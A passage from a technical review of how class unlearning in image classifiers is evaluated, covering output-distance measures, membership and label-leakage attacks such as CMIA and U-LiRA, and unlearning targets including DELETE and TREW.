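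In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from studying the removal of individual examples. They argue that comparing only accuracy with a retrained model is incomplete, because a model can match the retrained model's accuracy and still treat particular examples differently.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues overstate somewhat when they say that earlier evaluations of class unlearning focus only on the forget class's logit. Jensen–Shannon divergence uses all the outputs, and so does entropy, which Jeon and colleagues prefer for their membership attack. But entropy depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which classes receive them. A model that calls a car a frog with 80% confidence can have the same entropy as one that calls it a truck with the same confidence.

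### Why a raw logit means little alone

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit changes no probability, because the factor $e^c$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c e^{z_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k.$$

A class's probability depends only on the differences between its logit and the others. An automobile logit of $-2$ gives a probability of 10% if the other nine logits are also $-2$, but about 0.03% if the truck logit is 6 instead. A low logit for the forget class therefore does not imply a low probability, and two models with the same automobile logit may classify cars very differently.

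Baumhauer and colleagues' experiments show how much this constant can matter to a tester who sees raw logits. Their main method, normalization, deletes the output unit and then applies a linear correction to the remaining logits. The correction adds the same number to all the remaining logits of an image. That number is large for typical images of the forgotten class and close to zero for typical images of the others. Adding it changes no probabilities, so they found that normalization altered 0.0% of the labels that plain deletion gave.

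They then removed "airplane" from 100 small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, trained another 100 without airplanes, and fitted attacks to identify which group a network belonged to from its logits for a single image. A nearest-neighbour attack was right about 80% of the time after plain deletion and about 57% of the time after normalization. Most of its success after plain deletion had come from the overall level of the logits, which users can't observe if they see only probabilities.

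The averaged probabilities for airplanes after normalization also matched those of the retrained networks well. Since normalization does not change the probabilities, plain deletion must have matched them equally well. These networks were only 69.2% accurate, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found a much poorer match for a ResNet-18. The gap between deletion and retraining evidently varies with the network, but forget accuracy is zero in both cases.

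### A worked example

Suppose a retrained model and an unlearned model receive the same photograph of a car and give the following probabilities. The numbers are invented.

| Label | Retrained | Unlearned | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| truck | 0.80 | 0.111 | 0.689 |
| ship | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| airplane | 0.06 | 0.111 | 0.051 |
| six animals together | 0.04 | 0.667 | 0.627 |

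The unlearned model gives each of the nine retained classes a probability of 1/9. Any score based on the automobile probability is the same for both models. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is not zero:

$$TV(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |p_k - q_k| = \frac{1.378}{2} \approx 0.69.$$

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of labels. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same label. Here the set with the largest difference contains only "truck", and the difference is $0.80 - 0.111$.

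This second reading tells a tester what to do. Suppose someone picks one of the two models by a fair coin toss, draws a single label at random according to its probabilities, and shows the tester only that label. The best rule is to guess "retrained" if the label is "truck" and "unlearned" otherwise. It is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}(0.80) + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{8}{9}\right) = \frac{1 + TV}{2} \approx 0.84,$$

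against 0.5 for a tester who learns only whether the label was "automobile". With five independent labels, guessing "retrained" whenever at least three of them are "truck" is right more than 96% of the time. A tester who could read the probabilities themselves, and who knew what a retrained model does with cars, would need only one look.

If every run of either procedure gave these probabilities, the example would also limit how small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ could be in the definition of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning. The unlearned model picks an animal 16.7 times as often as the retrained one, so with $\delta = 0$, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least $\ln 16.7$, or about 2.8. With $\varepsilon = 0$, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.69, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless.

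An entropy test would catch this unlearned model, whose entropy is 2.20, compared with about 0.78 for the retrained one (if the animals share their 0.04 equally). It would miss a model that swapped the retrained model's probabilities for truck and frog, because the swap leaves the entropy unchanged. That model's total variation distance from the retrained model would be 0.79, which is larger than the unlearned model's.

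### What single-class tests do establish

A high forget accuracy is strong evidence of failure, since a retrained model scores zero. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned an original ResNet-18 on the retain set for a few epochs, hoping it would forget the removed class by itself, but it still labelled about 77% of the forgotten images correctly. That result is enough to reject the model without checking the probabilities it gives the other nine classes. The same test is also worth running on new images of the class, because a method might suppress the label on the 5,000 training cars but not on other cars.

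A low forget accuracy shows that the model no longer gives the forgotten label to the images tested. Sometimes that is enough, as it may be for a company that only has to stop its product from naming a particular person. Triantafillou and colleagues note that some researchers aim for the lowest possible forget accuracy, regardless of what retraining would give, while others think the goal should depend on the application. *Erased, but Not Gone* accepts output scores as useful measures of a model's predictions and of what it leaks to outside users, but rejects them as the only sign of success.

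A forget accuracy of zero is almost necessary for retrain equivalence, but far from sufficient. Several methods that achieve it are easy to distinguish from retrained models when an attack also uses the truck output.

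## Attacks: telling unlearned models from retrained ones by their outputs

Models retrained without the car class classify most cars as trucks, so a tester can check whether an unlearned model does the same. The Class Membership Inference Attack (CMIA) checks this using one number per image, the logit of the nearest retained class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and Sundaram, June 2025), an earlier version of the ICML paper by the same three researchers, described an earlier form of the attack called MIA-NN.

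### The game and the classifier

CMIA is a game between a challenger and an adversary. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, the challenger trains a model on all ten classes and then applies an unlearning method to remove the "automobile" class. On tails, it trains a model without that class from the start. The adversary, who knows which class is missing, receives the model and has to say how the coin landed. If the unlearning were exact, the adversary could do no better than guess.

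The adversary can work with test images of all ten classes and at least one shadow model, which it trains without cars. It doesn't need the challenger's training images. The adversary uses the shadow model to find the retained class nearest to car, which is the class whose single-logit classifier accepts the most car images. That class is truck.

The adversary then fits a fresh truck classifier to the logits of the challenger's model, again using only test images of the retained classes. With a single number as input, the classifier in practice comes down to a threshold $\tau_\theta$, and the score is the share of test cars above it:

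$$C(\theta) = \frac{1}{|T_f|}\sum_{x \in T_f} \mathbf{1}\big[z_{\text{truck}}(x;\theta) > \tau_\theta\big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $T_f$ is the set of test cars, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The evidence is the gap between this score and the retrained models' score.

Fitting a new threshold for every model is sensible because one network may give typical trucks a logit of 20 and another a logit of 8. With a fixed threshold, that gap would look like a difference in how the networks treat cars. But fitting a threshold for each model doesn't correct for shifts that vary from image to image. The normalization of Baumhauer and colleagues raises all the logits of a forgotten-class image together, so it could lift nearly every car over the truck threshold without changing any probabilities. It is therefore safer to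 use the truck probability, as the June 2025 version did.

### Results

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, retrained models scored 90.1%. Fine-tuning, which continues training the original model on the retain set, scored 76.7%. SCRUB scored 9.7%. It alternates between pushing the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeping them close on the retain set. SalUn scored 6.5%. It selects the weights that most affect the forget images and trains only those weights on random labels.

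Suppose the adversary learns only whether one randomly chosen car passed the threshold. If every run gave these scores, the best guess would be right with probability

$$\frac{1 + 0.901 - 0.065}{2} \approx 0.92$$

against SalUn, but only 0.57 against fine-tuning. More cars solve that problem. With 100 of them, an adversary who guesses "retrained" whenever at least 85 pass would be right about 97% of the time against fine-tuning as well. Real scores vary from one training run to the next, so the true figure is somewhat lower.

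An outsider can run the attack too. In the black-box version by Wang and colleagues, the adversary had only the test set, the output probabilities of the model under attack, and one shadow model, the car-free network trained on images that the original model had not used. The table below compares these results with two of the usual measures, forget accuracy and the ordinary membership inference score (the share of forgotten images that an attack classifies as non-members). Both measures are averaged over the removal of each of the ten classes in turn, while the last column is for cars only.

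| Model | Forget accuracy | Ordinary membership inference | Cars accepted as trucks, black-box CMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 100% | 83.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 96.5% | 66.8% |
| SVD | 0% | 97.2% | 47.9% |
| Random labels | 0% | 95.0% | 26.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 14.1% | 96.7% | 12.8% |
| Boundary Unlearning | 0% | 85.9% | 11.6% |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 0.9% | 100% | 9.2% |
| SalUn | 0% | 96.3% | 2.1% |

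SVD, from Kodge and colleagues, suppresses the features specific to the forgotten class. Sparse fine-tuning, from Jia and colleagues, drives many weights to zero during fine-tuning. Sparse fine-tuning has the most striking results in the table, because its outputs on car images are very different from a retrained model's even though it does well on the standard metrics. It matches the retrained model exactly on ordinary membership inference, comes within a percentage point of it on forget accuracy, and keeps 93.2% accuracy on the retained classes, against 94.8% for retraining.

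Fine-tuning does best in this table, perhaps because it doesn't train the model on cars at all. Random labels and SalUn train the model to classify most cars as something other than a truck, whereas fine-tuning lets the retained data determine the truck output. The drawback is a retained accuracy of 85.6%, the second lowest in the comparison after random labels.

With only one shadow model, the black-box adversary can't tell how much the reference score of 83.1% would change under another random seed. This uncertainty makes a gap of a few points hard to interpret, but it doesn't matter for a gap of seventy points.

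### The retrained score is the target

Retrained models leave about one car in ten below the truck threshold, and an unlearned model should do the same. A model that labelled every car as a truck could score 100% on CMIA, but it would fail the test because its score would be ten points too high.

Wang and colleagues overshot the target when they tested extreme settings of TREW, their unlearning method, which trains the model to shift a forgotten image's probability toward similar classes. At the most extreme setting, 95.3% of the cars passed, and accuracy on the retained classes fell from about 94% to 75.7%. Their tables nevertheless mark a higher CMIA score as better, and at one point they interpret the scores that way in the text. When they removed randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes one after another, the score was 96.3% for a single class and averaged 87.1% for ten, and they took these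 high scores as a sign that the model closely matched a retrained one. Showing that would require the retrained scores for the same classes. The retrained score for beavers is only about 75%, so 96% could be much too high.

Evaluators also have to set the target separately for each class, because retrained scores differ so much between classes. If the retrained model scores 75% on one class and 100% on another, and an unlearning method scores 90% and 85% on them, both averages are 87.5%, although the method is off by 15 percentage points on each class. Evaluators should therefore average the absolute gaps.

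### U-LiRA: the odds for one image at a time

In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) developed U-LiRA, a stronger attack for the removal of individual examples. They object to attacks that apply one decision rule to all images. Some images are much harder to learn and unlearn than others, so a given level of confidence can be suspicious for one image and normal for another. U-LiRA therefore fits a separate rule to each image.

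For an image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker repeatedly trains a model on data that include $x$, unlearns $x$, and records the probability $p$ that the result gives to $y$. The attacker also retrains without $x$ each time and records the same probability. Both sets of values go through the rescaling

$$\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which spreads out probabilities close to 0 and 1. The attacker then fits a normal curve to each set, with means $\mu_u$ and $\mu_r$ and variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$. If the model under test gives the rescaled value $o$, the estimated probability that it unlearned $x$ is

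$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_r,\sigma_r^2)}.$$

The attacker answers "unlearned" when the value is above one half. An accuracy of 50% over many trials is ideal, because it means this attack cannot tell the two kinds of model apart.

To estimate these curves well, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each one unlearn 40 different sets of 200 dog images, producing 10,240 unlearned models. For every dog image, 128 shadow models had unlearned it and 128 had never trained on it. Before any unlearning, both U-LiRA and a simpler attack that uses one rule for all images identified training images more than 78% of the time. SCRUB and sparse fine-tuning brought the simpler attack below 55%, which on its own would suggest near-perfect forgetting, but U-LiRA generally still did better. Both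 unlearning methods also made more than half of the remaining training images easier to identify than before. Naderloui and colleagues have since built a related attack, RULI, that measures the success of unlearning and the privacy risk separately.

Those experiments removed a few dog images and kept thousands, whereas Wang and colleagues adapted U-LiRA to the removal of all cars, using three shadow models that had unlearned cars and three trained without them. Lower scores are better. TREW scored 71.1%, and its variant TREW-2R had the best result at 67.7%. SCRUB scored 71.9%, fine-tuning 72.6%, SVD 79.3%, gradient ascent 84.5%, random labels 96.8% and SalUn 97.5%.

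No method brings the attack's accuracy close to 50%, the level of chance. If both kinds of error were equally common, an accuracy of 67.7% would mean that $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln(0.677/0.323)$, or about 0.74, with $\delta = 0$. For SalUn the lower bound would be about 3.7. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis reports that the new method cuts the gap to retrained models on U-LiRA by 19%, which matches the drop from 21.9 points above chance for SCRUB to 17.7 for TREW-2R.

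### Why SCRUB passes one attack and fails the other

On U-LiRA, SCRUB scores within a point of TREW and fine-tuning. On CMIA for cars, it scores 9.7%, compared with 76.7% for fine-tuning and 82.1% for TREW.

The original U-LiRA uses only the probability of the true label, which for a car is "automobile". It is far more sensitive than forget accuracy, since it can distinguish an automobile probability of one in ten thousand from one in a million. But like every score that depends only on the forget class's probability, it ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. SCRUB's objective rewards distance from the original predictions without specifying which classes the cars should be assigned to instead. A model unlearned with SCRUB may well give cars roughly the same automobile probability as a retrained model would, but misclassify them into different classes.

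CMIA can also miss a difference that U-LiRA detects. Suppose a retrained model gives cars an automobile probability of about $10^{-4}$ and an unlearned model gives them about $10^{-6}$, while both classify the same cars as "truck". CMIA would find no gap between the models. After rescaling, the two automobile probabilities are about $-9.2$ and $-13.8$, and if each has a standard deviation of 1.5, U-LiRA would be right about 94% of the time. TREW's results look like a mild case of this, with a small gap on CMIA and a U-LiRA accuracy well above 50%.

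The number of shadow models may matter too. Three networks give only a very rough estimate of variance. If the values are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times as large. Wang and colleagues use statistics for the class as a whole, which makes the estimates steadier but gives up part of what made U-LiRA strong. An attack with 128 models per image might tell SCRUB from retraining much more often than 71.9% of the time.

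SCRUB does well on U-LiRA but fails CMIA, and failing one attack is enough to refute retrain equivalence.

### Comparing all the outputs

A natural remedy is to compare all the outputs at once. The June 2025 version computed the total variation distance between the outputs of a retrained and an unlearned model on each forgotten image, then averaged the results. The average was 0.048 for gradient ascent, 0.049 for SalUn, 0.062 for fine-tuning, 0.090 for random labels and 0.188 for SVD. For three early variants of TREW, it was between 0.023 and 0.043.

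These numbers are surprisingly small and hard to reconcile with the truck classifier's results in the same version of the paper. An average distance of 0.049 means that the two models' truck probabilities for a car differ by less than five percentage points on average, yet the classifier rejected 77% of the cars after SalUn and almost none after retraining.

One possible explanation is that the calculation averaged the absolute differences over ten classes instead of taking half their sum. The published values would then be a fifth of the true distances and could never exceed 0.2, and none of them does. The true distances would be about 0.25 for SalUn, 0.45 for random labelling and 0.94 for SVD. This is a guess, but those values would be much easier to reconcile with the attacks.

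Even after this correction, fine-tuning would be further from retraining than SalUn is in total variation, yet fine-tuning does far better on CMIA. Total variation counts a misplaced five percent on any class, while CMIA counts only whether the truck output is above a threshold. An average distance also needs to be compared with the distance between two models retrained with different seeds.

### Recovering the forgotten labels

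Some attacks start from the unlearned model alone. *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships* (Sui, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Membership Recall Attack, which tries to restore the correct labels of forgotten images. The attacker has a pool of unlabelled images that mixes forgotten training images with ordinary test images. The unlearned model labels the pool, often wrongly, and a second network, the student, learns from those labels. The student trains on blends of two images, which makes it less sensitive to wrong labels.

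Next, the attacker selects the same number of images for each class, choosing those that the unlearned model and the student most confidently agree on, and trains the student further on them. The equal numbers matter because they bring back labels that the unlearned model now rarely uses. If the attacker has the unlearned model's weights, they train that model in the same way, and the two networks improve each other over several rounds.

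The recovery is often large. On CIFAR-10, a model treated with SalUn labelled 11.7% of the forgotten images correctly. The attack raised this to 61.5% without access to the weights and to 99.7% with access. For UNSC, another method that tries to leave the retained classes undisturbed, the figures were 3.1%, 51.3% and 92.1%. Sui and colleagues conclude that the more precisely a method forgets, the easier it is to recover what was forgotten.

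Their results lack a control needed to support that conclusion. The forget set contained half the images of five classes, so 2,500 images of each stayed in the training data. As with random removal, a model retrained on the remaining data would label most of the forgotten images correctly, probably about as often as test images, on which the original model's accuracy was 83.3%. By that standard, the 11.7% accuracy after SalUn is abnormally low, and the rise to 61.5% brings the model closer to a retrained one, so the attack may largely be undoing excessive forgetting.

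Their results for attackers with access to the weights are weak evidence that the unlearned models retain information about the forgotten images. After the attack, the SalUn model labelled 99.7% of the forgotten images correctly but only 82.9% of the test images, although both had been in the same unlabelled pool. For UNSC the figures were 92.1% and 77.4%. A retrained model should show no such gap. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the forgotten images come from five classes and the test images from all ten. Being sure would require test images from the same five classes. Without access to the weights, the advantage disappears. For SalUn, 61.5% of the forgotten images were then labelled correctly, against 69.7% of the test images.

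### Finding out which class is missing

In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the attacker a different task, identifying which class was removed. They reasonably assume that a company would overwrite the original model, so their attackers never have it.

Two of their attacks compare weights. The attacker keeps the feature layers of the unlearned model, trains many small final layers on top of them with images from various classes, and measures how closely each resembles the unlearned model's final layer. Layers trained on the forgotten class resemble that layer less. The other two attacks need no training images. For each class, the attacker starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to maximize the probability the model gives that class. The pictures still look like noise to a person, but the model's confidence becomes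 very high for a retained class and stays low for a forgotten one. An attacker with the weights can use gradients to find these pictures, while one without them has to use a genetic algorithm that recombines and mutates the most successful pictures.

This study did include retrained models. When one class was missing and the attacker had the weights, the noise-picture attack with a confidence threshold averaged 99.75% on retrained models, against 92.5% after gradient ascent and 100% for the three other unlearning methods. The best weight comparison scored 93.75% on retrained models and between 90% and 93% on the rest. These attacks work about as well on models that never learned the class. They detect that a class is absent, which is true of every retrained model, so their success is not evidence that unlearning failed. Resisting them would make an unlearned model distinguishable from a retrained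 one.

The weaker results of Zheng and colleagues should be reread against a higher baseline. They define success as the share of classes that the attacker correctly sorts into forgotten and not forgotten, and treat 50% as the level of guessing. But an attacker who always answers "nothing is missing" gets 90% when one class in ten is missing and 70% when three are. The noise-picture attack without access to the weights averaged about 77% with one class missing, which is below that baseline, and 74 to 76% with three missing, which is slightly above it.

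The paper's retrained models had a forget accuracy of 28.3% on MNIST, instead of close to zero, so they may not be a reliable control on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, their forget accuracy was 0.08%, as expected.

### Objections to CMIA

Wang and colleagues concede that their attack and their distance measure "remain heuristic and attack-specific", and that they have no proof limiting what a better attack could find. This matters for a method that passes CMIA, but hardly for one that fails, since a gap of eighty points is a real difference between the models whatever the theory behind the test. The small number of runs is also a weakness. If three retrained models all fell on one side of a threshold and three unlearned models on the other, the true error rate in each direction could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level, so three runs cannot put any formal lower limit on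 $\varepsilon$. A drop from 90% to 7% is very unlikely to be luck, but a gap like TREW's eight points might be.

CMIA uses a single neighbour, so a developer who knows about it can easily train a model to pass. The developer can raise the model's truck logit on cars and ignore how the model treats ship and airplane, or which particular cars it accepts. Two models can each accept 90% of the cars and still disagree about up to a fifth of them. CMIA is therefore most convincing for methods designed without it in mind, as most of those in the table were.

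The results also depend on how the tester builds the classifier. The June 2025 version reported, in effect, the share of cars rejected as trucks. Its appendix describes the classifier in two incompatible ways: as separating test images of trucks from other test images, and as separating retained training images from test images of trucks. In that version, Boundary Unlearning was close to retraining, with about 80% of cars accepted, and SVD was far from it, with about 6%. The later black-box results reverse their positions, with 11.6% for Boundary Unlearning and 47.9% for SVD. Different training data may explain part of this change, but hardly all of it. Fine-tuning stayed near the top in both versions and sparse fine-tuning near the bottom, so the broad finding holds, but the order of the methods in between shouldn't be given much weight.

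In their summary for general readers, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues write of "subtle traces of the deleted class" left in the model. For SalUn and random labelling, it is at least as likely that the model has kept little knowledge of cars and that the gap is a side effect of training on wrong labels. Either way, the adversary learns that the model was once trained on cars.

### When a class is a person

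Nobody is hurt if an outsider discovers that an image classifier once recognised cars, so a critic could fairly say that CMIA reveals information no one wants to keep secret.

In a face classifier with one class per person, the class itself is the private information. Wang and colleagues give the example of someone who withdraws consent to facial recognition, so all of that person's photographs must be removed. Suppose a clinic identifies its patients by face at the entrance and removes a former patient's class from its model. An employer who has a few ordinary photographs of this person and can query the model might find that its outputs for them differ from those of a model never trained on the person. The employer would then know that the person was once a patient and that someone later removed the record. The photographs needn't be ones the clinic used, since CMIA works with new images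 of the class.

A retrained model can reveal that a class is absent, but not whether it was ever present, so it would treat a person who left the clinic the same as a person who never went there. Zheng and colleagues argue that knowing which class was removed can harm the company, by exposing its internal affairs, and the user, by linking them to a deletion request. Their attack could reveal that one of the classifier's outputs is no longer used, even after retraining, but unless that output carries a name, an outsider learns only that somebody left. CMIA starts from a particular person's photographs and so ties the finding to that person. A company can delete the unused output, but the difference in how the model treats the photographs would remain.

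One part of the attack would be easier against a face classifier. To attack a car classifier, an adversary has to train a car-free model for comparison. With a face classifier, the adversary could also use photographs of people who have certainly never been to the clinic and measure how strongly the model assigns them to their nearest lookalike. The model was never trained on these people, so for them it is already equivalent to a retrained model.

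Other parts would be harder. Trucks look unusually similar to cars, but a stranger's face may resemble none of a few hundred patients, or several of them equally well. The retrained score would then be low or vary a great deal from person to person. The published CMIA results cover handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, plants and animals. Many face recognition systems also have no fixed classes and instead compare the representations of two photographs, so an attack on them would have to use representations rather than the logit of a neighbouring class.

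## Interventions: training a model to copy the retrained model's errors

An unlearning method that trains on the forgotten images needs a target output for each one. Every choice of target is a guess about what a retrained model would output for a forgotten image, such as one of a car, so comparing the methods also tests which guess is closest.

Suppose the original model gives a photograph of a car a probability of 0.94 for automobile, 0.03 for truck, 0.02 for ship, 0.01 for airplane and almost zero for the six animal classes. The table shows four possible targets for this image. The numbers are invented, and the last row depends on similarity scores introduced later in this section.

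| Target | Truck | Ship | Airplane | Each animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, on average | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Nearest wrong label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original probabilities, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Rescaled and tilted | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |

### Random labels

If every retained label is equally likely, the expected loss on a car is

$$-\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k \neq f} \log q_k,$$

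where $q_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. The loss is lowest when every $q_k$ is 1/9. A large network can memorise which label each training photograph happened to get, but nothing in a photograph predicts a random label, so an even spread is the best it can learn for new cars. Retrained models do nothing of the kind.

Chen and colleagues add that random labels also randomly shift the boundaries between retained classes. Training a network to label a car as a frog presumably also weakens the link between wheels and trucks. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the randomly relabelled model correctly classified 81.8% of the retained test images, compared with 85.7% for the retrained model, and it still recognised 10.4% of the forgotten training images.

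### The nearest wrong label

Boundary Shrink, the main method of Chen and colleagues, replaces the random label with one that the original model itself suggests. It changes every pixel of a forgotten image $x$ by a fixed amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the model's loss on the true label $y$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big).$$

The original model then classifies $x'$, and its prediction becomes the new label (a pseudo-label) for the unchanged image $x$. Training on the relabelled images then runs for ten epochs at a low learning rate. The technique for altering the image comes from work on adversarial examples, which are images altered just enough to fool a classifier, but here the alteration can be large because it doesn't need to go unnoticed.

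The resulting model scored 83.1% on retained test images and 5.9% on forgotten ones. Both scores were closer to the retrained model's than those of the model trained with random labels. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set came closer still, at 86.5% and 0.2%. Chen and colleagues reject fine-tuning because a membership inference attack succeeded fairly often against the fine-tuned model, and because fine-tuning takes much longer.

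In *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images*, Nahass, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a single-step search for the nearest label often gets stuck in a poor solution. They instead take many progressively smaller steps, with some random noise and an optional penalty for moving far from the original image. Boundary Shrink's update is the special case with no noise and no penalty. They prove that their search with noise converges to a point where the loss stops changing, but the proof doesn't show that the class it finds is the one a retrained model would choose.

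In the tests by Wang and colleagues, only 19.8% of cars were classified as trucks after Boundary Unlearning, a poor result for a method that aims at the nearest class. One possible reason is that a large pixel change makes an image look like noise, and the label a network gives to noise may have little to do with cars. The figure for SCAR was 51.9%. Kim and colleagues describe SCAR as moving the representations of forgotten images toward the nearest wrong class. It measures nearness between representations, using a distance that accounts for how widely each class spreads in each direction. SCAR differs from Boundary Unlearning in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

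Even when the label is right, training on it pushes the model toward too much confidence. The loss on the label "truck" keeps falling until the truck probability reaches 1, whereas retrained models are much less certain about cars than about their own training images. Chen and colleagues found that Boundary Shrink's outputs had roughly the retrained model's level of uncertainty, but their loss doesn't reward that uncertainty, so it presumably comes from stopping training early.

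Boundary Expanding is a faster alternative to Boundary Shrink that avoids choosing a retained class. It adds an eleventh output, trains the model to assign every car to it, and then deletes that output. On CIFAR-10, it was about 30 times faster than retraining, compared with about 5 times for Boundary Shrink. However, Boundary Expanding's forget accuracy was 9.0% and its retained test accuracy was 81.1%.

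Boundary Expanding may also push the truck output in the wrong direction. Like the original training on cars, it most strongly lowers the logits of the most probable wrong classes. It lowers automobile most at first and then, once automobile is low, probably truck.

### Rescaling is the same as deleting the output

A softer target keeps the original model's probabilities for the retained classes and enlarges them until they sum to one:

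$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k}{1 - p_f} \quad (k \neq f), \qquad \tilde p_f = 0.$$

In terms of logits, the common denominator of the softmax cancels:

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}}{\sum_{i \neq f} e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{i \neq f} e^{z_i}}.$$

The right-hand side is the softmax of a network without the forget class's output unit. Rescaling therefore gives exactly the same probabilities as deleting that unit, the baseline that Baumhauer and colleagues called naive unlearning.

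*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents DELETE, a method that uses this target. DELETE keeps a frozen copy of the original model, sets the copy's logit for the forgotten label to minus infinity, and trains the working model to match the resulting probabilities on the forgotten images. It uses no retained images. The paper's appendix proves the equality above. If training succeeded perfectly, the model's outputs on the forgotten images would be the same as those of the original model with the forgotten label's output unit removed. But training changes the weights, so nobody can undo the unlearning just by putting a unit back.

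Zhou and colleagues split the loss into two parts. If the target probability for the forget class is zero, then

$$\text{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, q) = -\log(1 - q_f) + \text{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \hat q).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_k a_k \log(a_k / b_k)$, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. $\hat q$ is the working model's output, rescaled over the retained classes. The first term measures how much probability is left on "automobile", and the second measures how the rest is divided among the other nine classes. A test of only the forget class's probability covers only the first term.

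Relabelling fits the same formula, with all the target probability on one label $r$. The second term becomes $-\log \hat q_r$, which is lowest when every other class has a probability of zero. Relabelling therefore gives the other retained classes a target, though a bad one, so Zhou and colleagues aren't quite right to say that it leaves them without supervision.

Their ablation on CIFAR-10 is the cleanest comparison of targets. They divided the original logits by a temperature $T$ before computing the target. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, moving the rescaled target toward the even spread that random labels teach on average. Retained test accuracy was 95.0% at $T = 1$, close to the retrained model's 95.2%, and fell to 76.9% at $T = 5$, 30.4% at $T = 10$ and 18.8% at $T = 15$. Forget accuracy was zero in every case. Part of the drop may come from using a learning rate chosen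 for $T = 1$, since ordinary random labelling, which they tuned separately, kept 82.2%. Still, moving the target far from the original model's probabilities for the retained classes clearly lowers accuracy on those classes.

These results provide little evidence about whether DELETE mislabels cars as a retrained model would, because the main comparisons use accuracies and a membership attack based on confidence. The best direct evidence comes from image segmentation, where a model labels each pixel. A segmentation model retrained without dogs may label a dog as a cat or a cow, and Zhou and colleagues' example images show DELETE doing the same.

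When a model must forget several classes at once, the published pseudocode blocks only each image's own label, not those of the other forgotten classes. If the model had to forget both cars and trucks, the target for a car image could still be mostly "truck", a label that no retrained model would use. Forget accuracy would not reflect this error, because "truck" is a wrong answer for a car.

### Why rescaling understates the pull of similar classes

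For an ideal classifier, rescaling would be exactly right. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of images in class $k$ and $g_k(x)$ the density of that class's images at $x$. The ideal probabilities are

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, g_k(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, g_j(x)}.$$

Removing a class takes one term out of the denominator and leaves the ratios between the other classes unchanged, as rescaling assumes. In the example with four clouds of points, rescaling the ideal four-class model would give the ideal three-class model.

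On its own training images of cars, a trained network's leftover probabilities understate how much cars resemble trucks. Training on these images lowers the probability of truck more than that of any other retained class, and the loss is the same whether the last 0.001 of probability goes to truck or to frog, so it does not encourage a sensible division. This might also explain why deletion worked well in the experiments of Baumhauer and colleagues, whose less accurate networks had presumably memorised less.

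Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny illustrates the problem with three classes, A, B and C, where B is closer to A than to C. A model retrained without B classifies most of B's points as A with high confidence. But the original model gave many of those points a higher probability of C than of A, so rescaling assigns them to C and puts the boundary between A and C in the wrong place.

### TREW: tilting toward similar classes

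TREW (Tilted REWeighting) corrects the rescaled target with a similarity score $s_k$ for each retained class. Wang and colleagues compute the scores from the class weight vectors in the original network's final layer. They first apply principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then take the cosine similarity between each retained class's vector and the forget class's vector. A softmax with an inverse temperature of 5 turns the cosines into scores that sum to one. A higher inverse temperature would make the scores more unequal.

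The target for a forgotten image is

$$q^*_k(x) = \frac{\tilde p_k(x)\, e^{\beta s_k}}{\sum_{j \neq f} \tilde p_j(x)\, e^{\beta s_j}}, \qquad q^*_f(x) = 0.$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. When $\beta$ is zero, the formula returns the rescaled probabilities, which are DELETE's target. A larger $\beta$ shifts more probability to similar classes.

The car from the beginning has rescaled probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 for truck, ship and airplane. If the scores are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and $\beta$ is 5, the three factors $e^{\beta s_k}$ are about 20.1, 3.5 and 2.1. Multiplying the probabilities by these factors gives 10.0, 1.2 and 0.4, and dividing by the sum gives about 0.87, 0.10 and 0.03. Ship's probability has fallen from two thirds of truck's to about an eighth.

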